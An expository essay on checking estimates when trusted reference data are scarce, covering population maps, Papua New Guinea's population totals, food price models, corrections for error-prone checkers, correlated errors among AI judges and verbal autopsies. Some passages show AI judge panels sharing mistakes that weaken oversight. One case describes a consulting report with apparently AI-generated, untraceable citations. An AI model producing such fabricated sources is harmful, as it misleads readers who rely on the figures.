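Because all five maps undercounted people, Láng-Ritter and colleagues thought the most likely cause was the input they share, national censuses that miss people in the countryside. They asked whether the United Nations estimate of 7.98 billion people in 2022 might leave out a significant part of humanity. Newspapers reported the idea, and The Independent ran the headline "There could be billions more people on Earth than previously thought".

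But even if the census is perfect, population maps can all be too low at dam sites, because reservoirs fill valley floors, where farmers often live. For example, a census unit of 100 square kilometres might have 10,000 people, 4,000 of whom live on 10 square kilometres of valley floor. A map that spreads everyone evenly will have the right total for the unit, but it will put only 1,000 people in the valley, a shortfall of 75%, and 3,000 too many on the hills.

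In December 2025 Uhl, Thomson and colleagues, a group of mapmakers and other specialists, published a rebuttal titled *Reply to: Global gridded population datasets systematically underrepresent rural population*. They argue that the study confuses missing data with misplaced data. Global maps treat lakes and rivers as fixed and do not record buildings that have since disappeared. A map of the population in 2000 may therefore use a picture of the land from many years later. If that picture postdates the Na Hang Dam, the map will show a lake where 4,000 people were still living in 2000, and the model will place those people on the surrounding land.

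If this explanation is right, the resettlement counts don't measure the same place at the same time as the maps. The counts describe the valley before the flood, while the maps describe it as if it were already flooded. Uhl and colleagues point out that the study could have tested this by looking for the opposite error. A map based on an old picture of the land should show people living in the middle of a new reservoir. A pattern of such overestimates would count against the claim that maps consistently leave out rural people.

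Another objection in the rebuttal is that the people displaced at the study's sites make up less than 0.05% of the world's population. This is a weak objection by itself, because a random sample can be far smaller than that and still give a good estimate, but these sites were not chosen at random. Engineers build dams in steep valleys beside rivers, and Láng-Ritter and colleagues acknowledge that their sites do not statistically represent rural areas worldwide. According to the study's *Peer Review File*, a referee raised a similar objection before publication, accepting the findings for small settlements near reservoirs but thinking that the study went too far in applying them to rural areas as a whole.

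WorldPop also reports, from the rebuttal, that the differences between the maps largely disappear when the analysis includes land up to five kilometres beyond the reservoirs. This fits the idea that the maps put the same people in slightly different places. But it cannot show that the totals are right. The dam authorities counted only the people inside the reservoir area, so there is no independent count for the surrounding land, and the maps could agree simply because they start from the same censuses.

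The mapmakers also have an interest in the outcome. Contributors to the rebuttal include WorldPop, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which makes GHS-POP, and a centre at Columbia University that distributes GPW and GRUMP. They know the maps well, so their account of the fixed lakes is credible. They estimate that reservoirs lead the maps to misplace only 1.2% to 1.9% of the world's rural population, and that figure deserves an independent check.

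That estimate covers only reservoirs, and maps misplace villagers for other reasons too. *Mapping the world population one building at a time* (2017) tested settlement data in one rural area and found that the data behind GHS-POP detected only about 4% of what was there (a recall of 0.04), while a newer method detected 84%. With so few villages detected, GHS-POP would have put many people in the wrong place even without a dam. Koebe and colleagues explain that such maps typically assign the residents of small settlements to the nearest larger one, and report finding similar problems in the forests of the Colombian Amazon.

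### Problems with the dates and the arithmetic

Koebe and colleagues wrote a separate critique. They are not fully independent of WorldPop, since two of them, Édith Darin and Douglas Leasure, also wrote a review with its director (Lazar, Boo and colleagues, 2025, in *Advances in Small Area Population Estimation*). But their examples are specific enough for others to check.

One objection concerns timing. Two of the three German dams in the study are at the Brombachsee and the Rothsee in Bavaria. The Brombachsee project took almost 30 years, and the authorities bought up the settlements in the valley soon after it began. By the date of the map, five to nine years before completion, the residents had probably gone. The study would still have counted them as people the map should have shown, so a correct figure of zero would have looked like a total failure. Láng-Ritter and colleagues also tested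 a gap of 10 to 14 years and concluded that their choice was robust, but even that gap would be too short for a project this long.

Only about 13 people lived at the Rothsee when resettlement took place, so a map showing seven would be off by only six people but have an error of 46%. This problem with small populations affects the results for individual countries, such as Germany, where an apparent shortfall of more than half comes from three sites with about 100 people in total. It does not apply to the overall figures of 53% to 84%, because the researchers calculated those by adding up everyone at all the sites. Those figures depend mainly on the large resettlement projects, and an error in the reported number for one of them could matter a great deal.

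Koebe and colleagues also extended the study's results to the whole world. They applied shortfalls of 32% and 80% to the official 2010 rural population of 3.24 billion and arrived at 1 to 2.6 billion uncounted people. But the study expresses each shortfall as a share of the true number, so the implied number of uncounted people is even higher. With an 80% shortfall, 3.24 billion would be only 20% of the real rural population, which would be 16.2 billion. No one believes that 13 billion people are uncounted, so the shortfalls at dam sites cannot apply to the countryside in general.

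The researchers have since moved away from that reading and conceded the main point of the rebuttal. In a note added to the Aalto University press release, they state that the study does not estimate the effect on the world's population total, and that people who are in the wrong place on the map may still have been counted.

The study still supports the narrower finding that, at these sites, maps for the years up to 2010 placed far too few people on land that later became a reservoir. Anyone who used such a map to plan a clinic in one valley, or to estimate how many people a dam would displace, could have been badly wrong, though totals for a whole province may have been fine. Because nobody in the dispute compared a census with an independent count of the same area, the study cannot show that rural censuses miss half the population, and the rebuttal doesn't show that they are complete.

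Dams still under construction would allow a better test. Researchers could save today's maps, which cannot already contain the new lake, and compare them with resettlement counts from the next few years. They would need to record when each family left, and compare populations in the wider district as well as in the valley. The sites would still all be river valleys, so the results would need support from other kinds of places. Láng-Ritter and colleagues suggest using resettlement for surface mines.

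### Papua New Guinea's four totals

In Papua New Guinea the dispute concerned the size of the whole population. Four figures have circulated in recent years:

| Figure | Population |
|---|---|
| Official estimate in use in 2022 | 9.4 million |
| Leaked satellite-based estimate, 2022 | about 17 million |
| Published model estimate for 2021 | 11,781,559 |
| Census count, 2024 | 10,185,363 |

The leaked estimate was about 80% higher than the official one. With national income unchanged, a population of 17 million would have meant 45% less income per person and far more people for every school and clinic to serve than the government had planned for. The government was then accused of suppressing the figure.

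The PNG National Statistical Office's *National Population Estimate 2021*, a leaflet for the public, explains that the later estimate came from a bottom-up model. WorldPop carried out the work, with technical leadership from the United Nations Population Fund and money from the Australian government. The modellers began with places that had recent counts, which came from a listing of urban buildings and from household surveys by Rotarians Against Malaria, a charity that distributes mosquito nets. They then looked for statistical relationships between the number of residents and features such as lights at night, the slope of the land and the distance to health services, and used those relationships to estimate the population of places without a recent count. The leaflet does not mention machine learning.

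The model uses data from the net surveys, so they cannot serve as an independent check on it. The surveys may also be biased. If a charity gives out nets according to household size, families have a reason to include a cousin who lives elsewhere, and the model would then overestimate the population of villages that no surveyor visited. The leaflet gives the total as an exact number of people, without an error range. Its only caveats are that accuracy differs between the national and local levels and that the estimate does not replace a census.

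It also does not mention the 17 million or what changed between the two estimates. In a bottom-up model, a modest difference in one input can produce a gap of this size. If the country had 2.5 million occupied homes, 17 million people would mean 6.8 in each home, and 11.78 million would mean 4.7. The extra five million could come from assuming two more people per home, or from software that counted sheds and abandoned huts as homes. Without the inputs and calculations behind the leaked figure, an outsider cannot tell which, if either, happened.

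The allegation of suppression remains unproven for a similar reason. Officials may have pressed for a lower figure because they disliked the first, but the second figure would also be lower if statisticians had corrected a mistake. To tell which happened, an investigator would need both versions of the model and the correspondence about them, which only a body with legal powers could demand. The second estimate is not an independent check on the first, because both came from models that use satellite data.

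The 2024 census is a better test because it came after both models, so neither could have used it, and because its errors have different causes. Enumerators miss people when they cannot reach a village or nobody answers the door, whereas a model goes wrong when its sample areas differ from the rest of the country. The census found 1.6 million fewer people than the model had estimated, but that estimate was for three years earlier. If the population grew by 2% a year in between, the model's figure for 2024 would have been about 12.5 million, and the gap would be 2.3 million.

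Critics have challenged the census too. If it missed one person in seven, the true population in 2024 would have been about 11.9 million, fairly close to the model's estimate. An undercount of that size is plausible, since South Africa's 2022 census may have missed an even larger share. The leaked figure of 17 million is hard to believe because the census would have had to miss at least 40% of the population. The range of possible totals is still wide, but a post-enumeration survey like South Africa's could narrow it.

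### Food prices and the limits of correlation

Prices are easier to check than populations because anyone can go to a market and ask. But they change quickly, and in poor or dangerous regions official price collectors may visit only some markets in some months. The World Bank uses machine learning to estimate the missing prices. In a test covering northern Nigeria from 2019 to 2021, researchers compared these estimates with prices that volunteers had submitted by phone, and compared the volunteers' prices with those that trained enumerators had collected. The sources were closely correlated, although how closely depended on the food and the type of market.

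The design has an advantage over checking a model against its own training data, because volunteers who report what they paid have different weaknesses from a model that infers prices from other markets and months. The volunteers may cluster in towns, or report the price of a bowl of maize instead of the required price per kilogram. The enumerators help expose such mistakes. But a volunteer who buys at a stall and an enumerator who asks a wholesaler can both report correctly and still disagree, because they have measured different prices.

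Correlation is a limited measure of accuracy, however. It runs from −1 to 1 and shows how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. If maize costs 200, 220, 260 and 300 naira per kilogram in four successive months, and a model estimates 160, 176, 208 and 240, the model is 20% too low every month but the correlation is still 1. If a charity used the model's figures to set the value of food vouchers, each family could buy only four fifths of the intended ration.

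The same model would be fine for measuring inflation, since both series rise by 50%. But an error of a fixed amount would distort measured inflation as well. If the model were always 50 naira too high, it would show prices rising 40%, from 250 to 350, and the correlation would still be perfect.

Rising prices can also produce a high correlation by themselves. Suppose the real price over six months is 100, 112, 108, 122, 118 and 132, and a model adds 6 every month, giving 100, 106, 112, 118, 124 and 130. The correlation is about 0.91, even though the model missed both months when the price fell. Nigerian food prices rose sharply during the test period, so two sources could agree closely on the general rise and still disagree about whether maize became cheaper after a harvest.

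Auditors can catch these errors with a few more calculations. They can average the differences between estimated and observed prices to check whether the estimates are too high or too low overall, and average the sizes of those differences to see how far off a single estimate is likely to be. Correlating month-to-month price changes removes most of the effect of a shared upward trend. Auditors should do each calculation separately for every food and type of market, because opposite errors for rice and maize can cancel out.

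## Faulty reference data and agreement between AI systems

An auditor who compares a model's maize prices with a volunteer's, or asks a second AI system to grade the first, is testing one fallible source against another. If she knows how often the checker errs, she can correct for it with simple arithmetic. If the error rate is unknown, she can still learn something by comparing several imperfect checkers, but the result will be misleading if they make the same mistakes.

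### A checker with known error rates

A checker's sensitivity is the share of wrong outputs it flags, and its specificity is the share of correct outputs it passes. Suppose a checker with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 flags 20% of a map's cells. The map's error rate is probably not 20%, because some flags are false alarms and the checker has missed some errors.

Rogan and Gladen published the standard correction in 1978. The flagged share is made up of 80% of the wrong cells and 10% of the correct ones, so an auditor can work backwards from it:

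true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a checker flags 20% of a map's cells, catches 80% of errors and passes 90% of correct cells, the corrected error rate is (0.20 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.10 ÷ 0.70, or about 14%. In a map of 1,000 cells, about 143 would be wrong. The checker would catch 114 of them and wrongly flag 86 correct cells, for a total of 200 flags. The correction gives the total number of errors but doesn't show which flags are false alarms or which cells contain the 29 missed errors.

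*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula for AI judges, whose sensitivity and specificity are estimated from a calibration set of answers that people have graded by hand. If the calibration set is small, the corrected error rate is very uncertain. For example, if the auditor measured the specificity of 0.9 on only 100 correct cells, its real value could be anywhere from about 0.84 to 0.96, and the corrected error rate could be from 6% to 21%.

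The correction is less reliable when the checker is weak. If a checker flags cells at random, its sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, and the formula divides by zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction becomes unstable as the sum approaches 1. If both rates were 0.55, a change of one percentage point in the flagged share would move the estimate by ten percentage points.

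The correction also fails when the checker flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that monitored AI agents handling transactions. In one batch the judge reported no defects, while human reviewers confirmed 23. When the flagged share is zero, the formula gives an error rate of zero or below, however low the judge's sensitivity.

Even a good calibration set gives a checker's error rates only for cases like those in the set. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide which of 65,704 pairs of items from different reviewers of scientific papers were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, the model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The study applied these rates to the full set and acknowledged that this assumes they are constant. Where reference data are scarce, that assumption is hard to avoid and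 hard to test, because people can measure a checker's error rates only where some reference data exist.

### Two checkers and no trusted answers

Veterinary researchers often have only several imperfect tests for an infection. Hui and Walter showed that applying two such tests to two populations can be enough to estimate the error rates of both tests and the true infection rate in each population.

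The same method could work for a map. Suppose two AI systems, A and B, look for wrong cells in two provinces, with 1,000 cells in each:

| | Both flag | Only A flags | Only B flags | Neither flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Province 1 | 227 | 153 | 83 | 537 |
| Province 2 | 116 | 124 | 64 | 696 |

Each row has to add up to 1,000, so it contains three independent quantities, and the table contains six. There are also six unknowns: the sensitivity and specificity of each system and the true error rate in each province. If the systems err independently, the probability that both flag a wrong cell is the product of their sensitivities, and the probability that both flag a correct cell is the product of their false-alarm rates. Similar equations hold for the other columns.

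If both systems do better than guessing, only one solution fits, and the auditor can find it without visiting any cells. In that solution, A has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, B has 0.7 and 0.95, and 40% of the cells in Province 1 and 20% in Province 2 are wrong. In Province 1, A and B would both flag 0.8 × 0.7 × 400 = 224 wrong cells and 0.1 × 0.05 × 600 = 3 correct ones, or 227 in total.

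*Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists three conditions for the method. The two populations must have different infection rates, each test must work equally well in both, and the tests must be independent given the animal's true status. For the map, this last condition means that once we know a cell is wrong, knowing A's verdict doesn't help us predict B's.

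The same table could come from a worse map. Suppose 50% of the cells in Province 1 and 25% in Province 2 are wrong, and A and B have sensitivities of 0.66 and 0.57. If the two systems were independent, about 15% of the errors would escape both. If trees hide the same houses from both systems, so that 22% escape both, every count in the table could stay the same. The method would still give error rates of 40% and 20%, and no one could detect the mistake from the data.

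More populations or tests can help. *Determination of the Diagnostic Performance of Laboratory Tests* compared two COVID-19 tests in three groups of people, which gives nine independent quantities for seven unknowns. It then added two unknowns for the tendency of the tests to err together. Three tests on one population give seven quantities for seven unknowns, according to *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, but the tests must again be independent.

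Researchers sometimes know beforehand that two tests are unlikely to make independent errors. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis* evaluated four tests on sheep and goats, and allowed for shared errors between two of the tests because both measure the same biological process. Two building detectors that read the same satellite images are also unlikely to make independent errors.

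The method also needs many cases. For a planned trial of a cattle tuberculosis test, *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity* estimated that 50,000 samples would measure a sensitivity of 70% to within about 5 points. Running two AI systems on that many map cells may cost very little, however, and shared mistakes are usually a bigger obstacle for AI outputs than the number of cases.

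### What agreement is worth

If two AI systems each answered yes/no questions correctly 80% of the time and their mistakes were independent, they would agree on 68% of cases. Both would be right on 64% and both wrong on 4%. If they instead agreed on 90% of cases because they shared most of their mistakes, both would be right on 75% and both wrong on 15%.

An auditor without an answer key sees only that the systems agree 90% of the time. If she assumes that they are equally accurate and err independently, she will solve *a*² + (1 − *a*)² = 0.9 for their accuracy *a* and get about 95%. She will also believe that almost every answer they agree on is right, although one in six of those answers is wrong.

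Disagreement is more useful to her, because on a yes/no question it means that one of the two systems is wrong. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, developed a rule that sends a case to a human expert when a group of models is divided or when small changes to the input alter the answers. In their tests, groups of models let fewer errors through than a single model did, but referred moderately more cases. They caution that models may agree and still be wrong. In the example above, an expert who reviewed every disagreement would find only five of the 20 errors that the first system makes in every 100 cases.

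### How often language models share mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models in pairs, measuring how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions answered by 71 models, they did so 60% of the time, while random choices among the three wrong options would match 33% of the time. On a second set, answered by 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

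Models can easily agree on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict, since one wrong option is often more plausible than the others. But Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend in 130 models. They compared each model with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Accurate models often agree simply because they are often right, so the researchers measured agreement beyond what chance would produce. For the two systems above, the basic calculation is (0.90 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69, where 0 means no more agreement than independent systems would show. The study's measure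 also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

These similarities distort the grades that AI judges give. In one of Goel and colleagues' examples, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from a smaller model in its own family as correct, and 67% of answers from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions with known answers, the smaller model scored 41% and Llama 51%. The pattern extended beyond families, as all nine judges favoured models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy.

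Kim and colleagues found that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because a judge accepts wrong answers it would have given itself. An auditor who measures a judge's error rates on one model therefore can't safely use them to correct its grades for another. Kim and colleagues recommend a separate calibration for every pair of judge and model.

### How many independent votes a panel contains

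Developers often ask several AI judges to vote, hoping that their mistakes will cancel out. A common formula, the same kind that statisticians use for clustered samples, shows how much a panel loses when judges share errors:

equivalent independent judges = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × average correlation)

The correlation is 0 if the judges err independently and 1 if they err on exactly the same cases.

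*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families as judges of whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. Across 1,000 cases, the average correlation between judges was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 cases, but fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9% of the time.

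A vote of the whole panel was right on 72.0% of cases, and the best single judge on 71.8%. Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagree, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings. But case difficulty, measured by human disagreement, explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall compared with independent judges.

More recent models have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked judges which of two responses was better, and compared several panels on the same 400 pairs:

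| Panel | Judges | Equivalent independent judges | Average accuracy of one judge | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 5 | 2.8 | 66% | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 1.4 | 92% | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 6 | 1.9 | 89% | 90.0% |
| All of the above | 11 | 3.8 | 78% | 91.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Adding weaker models to the panel made its errors more independent but its vote less accurate than that of the three strong models alone. More independent errors therefore don't always make a panel more accurate, although they make its agreement stronger evidence relative to its members' accuracy.

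Ignoring shared errors can also make one set of responses falsely appear better than another. Hossain and colleagues had ten judges vote on samples of 100 pairs, and tested whether one set was significantly better than the other. They found a significant difference in 79% of the samples when they treated the votes as 1,000 independent observations, and in 52% when they counted each pair once.

### Estimating quantities, and errors in the answer key

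Judges choose between a few options, but a system that estimates a population or a price has to produce a number. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested 15 freely downloadable models on 529 questions about quantities that people can normally only estimate. All the models tended to overestimate quantities below about two million and underestimate larger ones. After the researchers removed this pattern, the errors of different models on the same question still had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.69.

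Averaging thirty answers from the same model reduced its error by a median of only 1.7%. If the answers had been unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been at least 74%. After three rounds in which the members of a team saw each other's answers and revised their own, the spread of answers had fallen by 93%, but the error they shared had barely changed, so the spread would have been a badly misleading margin of error. These models were fairly small and ran with extended reasoning switched off, so larger ones may make smaller errors.

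Some of the error these models share might come from the answer key. If the key is wrong and every model is right, the test will record a unanimous mistake. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5% of the questions as possibly having a wrong answer in the key. Removing those questions made little difference, so faulty keys explain only a small part of the shared error.

An answer key is harder to check when only a few specialists work on it. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models a test that included 305 multiple-choice questions, and the best model got 90.5% of these right. Experts reviewed every question, but most areas of law had only one reviewer, and no second expert coded the answers independently. If 3% of the key were wrong and the model had answered those questions correctly, almost a third of its apparent errors would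 be correct answers.

### When people share mistakes

Human annotators can also mislead an auditor when they all make the same mistakes. Khan's *How Do You Grade the Graders?* describes how the AI company Qure.ai turns calls to a health hotline in Mozambique into data. Callers speak Portuguese and sometimes switch to Changana or Makhuwa mid-sentence. Three annotators transcribe and translate the calls and record facts such as the disease a caller asks about.

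The usual way to check annotations is to give three annotators the same calls and see whether they agree. Khan rejected this because three people who mishear the same muffled word will still agree. Instead, each batch of 30 calls includes three that doctors or other trusted staff have already annotated, and the annotators don't know which three. The annotators' scores on these calls show how often they are right, as long as the trusted staff didn't mishear the same word. Khan reports no results from the scheme. An annotator also has to finish ten batches before the company has even 30 scores.

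A model trained on faulty labels can learn to reproduce them, so its agreement with the labels does not show that they are correct. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers on photographs that people had labelled. In some sets, 40% of the labels were wrong. After 40 passes through the data, the models reproduced at least 99% of the wrong labels in those sets, so checking for disagreements between model and label found at most 1% of the errors.

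The researchers got better results by examining how each photograph would change the model's internal weights if training continued. In the sets with the most labelling errors, this method found between 31% and 72% of the wrong labels, and at least 94% of the labels it flagged were in fact wrong. The paper is a preliminary version, and these tests used ordinary photographs, so it is unclear how well the method would work on other kinds of images, such as satellite images of villages.

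### Estimating the errors nobody found

Two reviewers can also use capture–recapture to estimate how many errors they both missed. The method comes from wildlife research, where ecologists mark some of the animals they catch and count how many marked animals appear in a second catch.

Suppose two people separately check an AI-drafted survey report. One finds 20 errors and the other 15, with 10 in common, so together they have found 25. The second reviewer found 10 of the first reviewer's 20 errors, which suggests that she catches about half of all errors. If her 15 are half of the total, there are 30 errors (20 × 15 ÷ 10), and five remain undiscovered.

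This assumes that the second reviewer is equally likely to notice errors the first one found and errors the first one missed. Suppose the report contains another 30 errors that neither can recognise because both rely on the same outdated list of districts. The reviewers would find the same errors as before, but the true total would be 60, with 35 still undiscovered.

Errors that are hard to see have a similar effect, even if the reviewers never speak to each other. If there are 20 obvious errors that each reviewer has a 70% chance of finding, and 40 subtle ones that each has a 5% chance of finding, each reviewer will find 16 errors on average, with about ten in common. The formula will then give a total of about 26 errors instead of 60, because the obvious errors make the reviewers look more thorough than they are. All of Kohli's judges got the same 51 cases wrong, which shows how many errors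 judges can miss together, and no comparison of their answers could have exposed those errors.

The estimate can also be too high. If the reviewers concentrate on different chapters, they will find few errors in common even if both are careful, and the formula will overestimate the total. Chance also matters when the numbers are this small. With 12 errors in common instead of 10, the estimated total would be 25, and with eight it would be about 38.

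An auditor can separately measure how thorough the reviewers are by planting errors in the report, much as Qure.ai hides annotated calls. If the reviewers find only half of the planted errors, they have probably missed many real ones. But this method shows only whether reviewers miss the kinds of errors that somebody thought to plant.

### Causes of death from family interviews

Officials in the World Health Organization's African region register fewer than 10% of deaths, according to *Comparison of causes of stillbirth and child deaths*. Many countries therefore use verbal autopsies, in which a trained interviewer asks the family about the dead person's symptoms. A computer program then assigns a cause of death. Three widely used programs are simpler than modern AI. The Expert Algorithm follows fixed rules, while InSilicoVA and InterVA are statistical models that calculate the probability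 of each cause.

To find out how often these programs are wrong, researchers need to compare their results with more reliable diagnoses. The Child Health and Mortality Prevention Surveillance network (CHAMPS) provides some from sites in Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Kenya, Mali, Mozambique, Sierra Leone and South Africa. If the parents of a dead child agree, staff take small tissue samples and test them for infections, which typically takes four months. A panel of specialists then reviews the evidence and decides on the cause of death.

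*Country-specific estimates of misclassification rates of computer-coded verbal autopsy algorithms* (Pramanik, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) compared the programs with the panel's decisions on 1,379 newborns and 1,080 older children under five. For newborns, the programs identified 62% to 85% of deaths from prematurity, but only 12% to 22% of deaths from sepsis, meningitis and other infections. They attributed 31% to 44% of those infection deaths to prematurity.

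The correction extends Rogan and Gladen's idea from two categories to many. The number of deaths the program reports for each cause is the sum of those it assigned correctly and those it wrongly assigned from other causes. If researchers know the rates of correct and wrong assignment, they can solve for the true numbers. *VA-Calibration* (Pramanik, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes software that does this.

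Suppose there are only two causes, and a program recognises 90% of prematurity deaths and 40% of infection deaths. Of 1,000 newborn deaths, it attributes 700 to prematurity and 300 to infection. The true numbers are then about 333 deaths from prematurity and 667 from infection, since 40% of 667 plus 10% of 333 is 300. A health ministry that used the raw figures would think that prematurity killed more than twice as many newborns as infection, when infection actually killed about twice as many as prematurity.

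More interviews would only narrow the range around the wrong number, as with the roadside visits to map cells. The corrected estimate has a wider range because it includes uncertainty about the program's error rates.

That uncertainty is large because there are few reference cases. An earlier study, *Modeling Structure and Country-specific Heterogeneity in Misclassification Matrices* (2023), had 570 cases from six countries. Five possible causes give 25 combinations of true and assigned cause, so each country had on average fewer than four cases per combination. Researchers had previously pooled the countries to get around this, but error rates differ too much between them. For example, the Expert Algorithm recognised 6% of newborn infection deaths in South Africa and 31% in Kenya.

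Pramanik and colleagues therefore use a compromise. They assume that each program has a fixed probability of identifying each cause correctly, and that when it is wrong, it tends to assign the same few causes. With six causes, this reduces the number of unknown rates from 30 to 11. The model then allows the rates to depart from this pattern, and each country's rates to depart from the average, as far as the data support it. The country-specific rates were closer to the observed rates than the pooled rates were, by 34% to 38% for newborns and 13% to 24% for older children. A more flexible model usually fits its own data better, so a test on deaths not used in the fitting would be stronger evidence.

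They applied the rates for Mozambique to a national survey with interviews about 1,192 newborn and 2,812 child deaths. The correction raised the share of newborn deaths from infection and lowered the shares from prematurity and complications during birth. Among older children, it raised the share from malaria and lowered the share from pneumonia.

Combining the three programs doesn't remove the need for tissue samples, because all three work from the same interview. If a mother doesn't mention that her baby had a fever, none of the programs can take it into account. A simple vote among the programs could therefore repeat their shared tendency to mistake infection for prematurity. The researchers instead combine the programs' results using each one's measured error rates.

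The corrected figures depend on how well the CHAMPS deaths represent the rest of the country. Families near a surveillance site may live closer to a hospital and describe symptoms differently from families in remote villages. For countries without a site, the software uses average error rates with a wider margin of uncertainty, and nobody can test those rates without local tissue samples. The reference diagnoses also aren't fully independent, because the panel reviews all the evidence, including the family interview. A misleading interview could lead both the panel and the program to the same wrong cause, making the program look more accurate than it is. CHAMPS has no reference diagnoses for anyone over five, so researchers cannot yet correct the figures for adult deaths this way.

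## Checks that need no local reference data

An auditor without tissue samples, field counts or independent price records can still test an AI output. She can look for contradictions in it, compare a quoted figure with its source, or see how the same system performs on cases elsewhere with known answers. Some of these checks take very little effort and can be applied to every output, but each misses certain errors.

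### Numbers that cannot all be right

If a model reports 210,000 women and 190,000 men in a district with a total population of 430,000, an auditor can tell that at least one of the numbers is wrong without visiting the district. The size of a contradiction also sets a minimum for the error. If a chatbot gives a village's population as 400, then as 700 when the user rewords the question, at least one answer is off by 150 or more, whatever the true number is.

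Matching answers don't limit how large the error could be. If the chatbot answers 400 both times, the village could still have 4,000 people. Checking that the parts add up to the total also misses errors that change every figure by the same proportion.

Consistency checks are useful for forecasts because nobody has the answers yet. The probabilities that an event will and will not happen must add up to 100%. If a model gives a 60% chance that a government will declare a drought and, asked separately, a 55% chance that it won't, at least one of the two is too high by 7.5 percentage points or more. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on questions of this kind. The model failed the check on opposite questions in 43% of cases and the check on reworded questions in 27%.

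The researchers then adjusted the model's forecasts to make its answers to opposite questions more consistent, and after four rounds the failure rate on those questions had fallen to 9%. But making answers consistent adds no information about the events. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question would always pass both checks and would be useless to a relief agency deciding where to send food.

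If developers force a system's outputs to obey a rule, the outputs' obeying it is not evidence of accuracy. An auditor learns more by checking relationships that the developers did not build in. For example, last year's population plus births and arrivals, minus deaths and departures, must equal this year's population. If separate models estimate each of these figures and the two sides differ by 50,000 people, at least one model is wrong, although the auditor can't tell which.

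### The $200 billion in EY's report

A reader can use simple arithmetic to run the same kind of check on a document. *Points of Attack* (2025), a report by the Canadian branch of the consulting firm EY, covers fraud in shop and airline loyalty schemes. Its summary puts the global value of loyalty points at more than $200 billion and the unused share at 30–50%, but page 10 gives $200 billion as the value of the unredeemed points alone.

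GPTZero, a company that sells tools for detecting AI-written text, points out the mismatch in *Chasing the Hallucinations*. If at most half of all points are unredeemed and those are worth $200 billion, all points together must be worth at least $400 billion. Ghani, an accounting manager writing in a magazine for accountants, calculates that if all points are worth $200 billion, the unredeemed ones are worth only $60 billion to $100 billion. He argues that an analytical review, in which accountants test whether figures make sense together, would have caught the error.

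The contradiction is less certain than these critics suggest. Both passages could be true if $200 billion is the value of all the points now in customers' accounts, which are unredeemed until somebody spends them, and "unused" refers only to points that nobody will ever spend. The web summary, EY's *Reinforce loyalty program safeguards*, can be read this way because it describes more than $200 billion in unredeemed value, of which 30–50% goes unused. Two conflicting figures prove an error only if they describe the same quantity, and EY's wording doesn't make clear whether these do.

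Other figures in the report conflict more plainly. Page 6 gives 89% as the rise in loyalty fraud since 2019, while page 11 gives it as the rise between 2018 and 2019. Page 6 also puts fraudulent redemptions in the United States at $3.1 billion, against about $1 billion a year on page 11. The two dollar figures come from different organisations and may be rival estimates, but EY does not explain the gap.

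General knowledge is not enough to tell which version of the $200 billion figure is right. $200 billion is about $150 for each of the roughly 1.3 billion people in rich countries, and $400 billion is about $300 each. Neither is absurd. GPTZero learned more by looking for the sources. EY's reference list cited a Forbes article for one version and a McKinsey report for the other, and GPTZero could find neither. It traced the McKinsey reference to a blog post published six months earlier, which cited the same missing report.

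GPTZero concluded that the text was largely AI-generated, though it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. EY Canada withdrew the report and said it was reviewing how the report came to be published, according to Information Age's *EY retracts cyber report littered with AI errors*.

### Tracing a number to its official source

Software can do some of this tracing automatically if the sources are organised as data. Proof-Carrying Numbers, a method developed at the World Bank, checks whether a number in a chatbot's answer matches the official figure that the chatbot retrieved. Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, describes a user who asks how fast the Philippine economy grew in 2024. The system fetches a World Bank database record containing the country, year, indicator, value and an identifying code. The language model must attach that code to the number in its answer.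 Before the user sees the answer, a separate program looks up the code and compares the number with the record.

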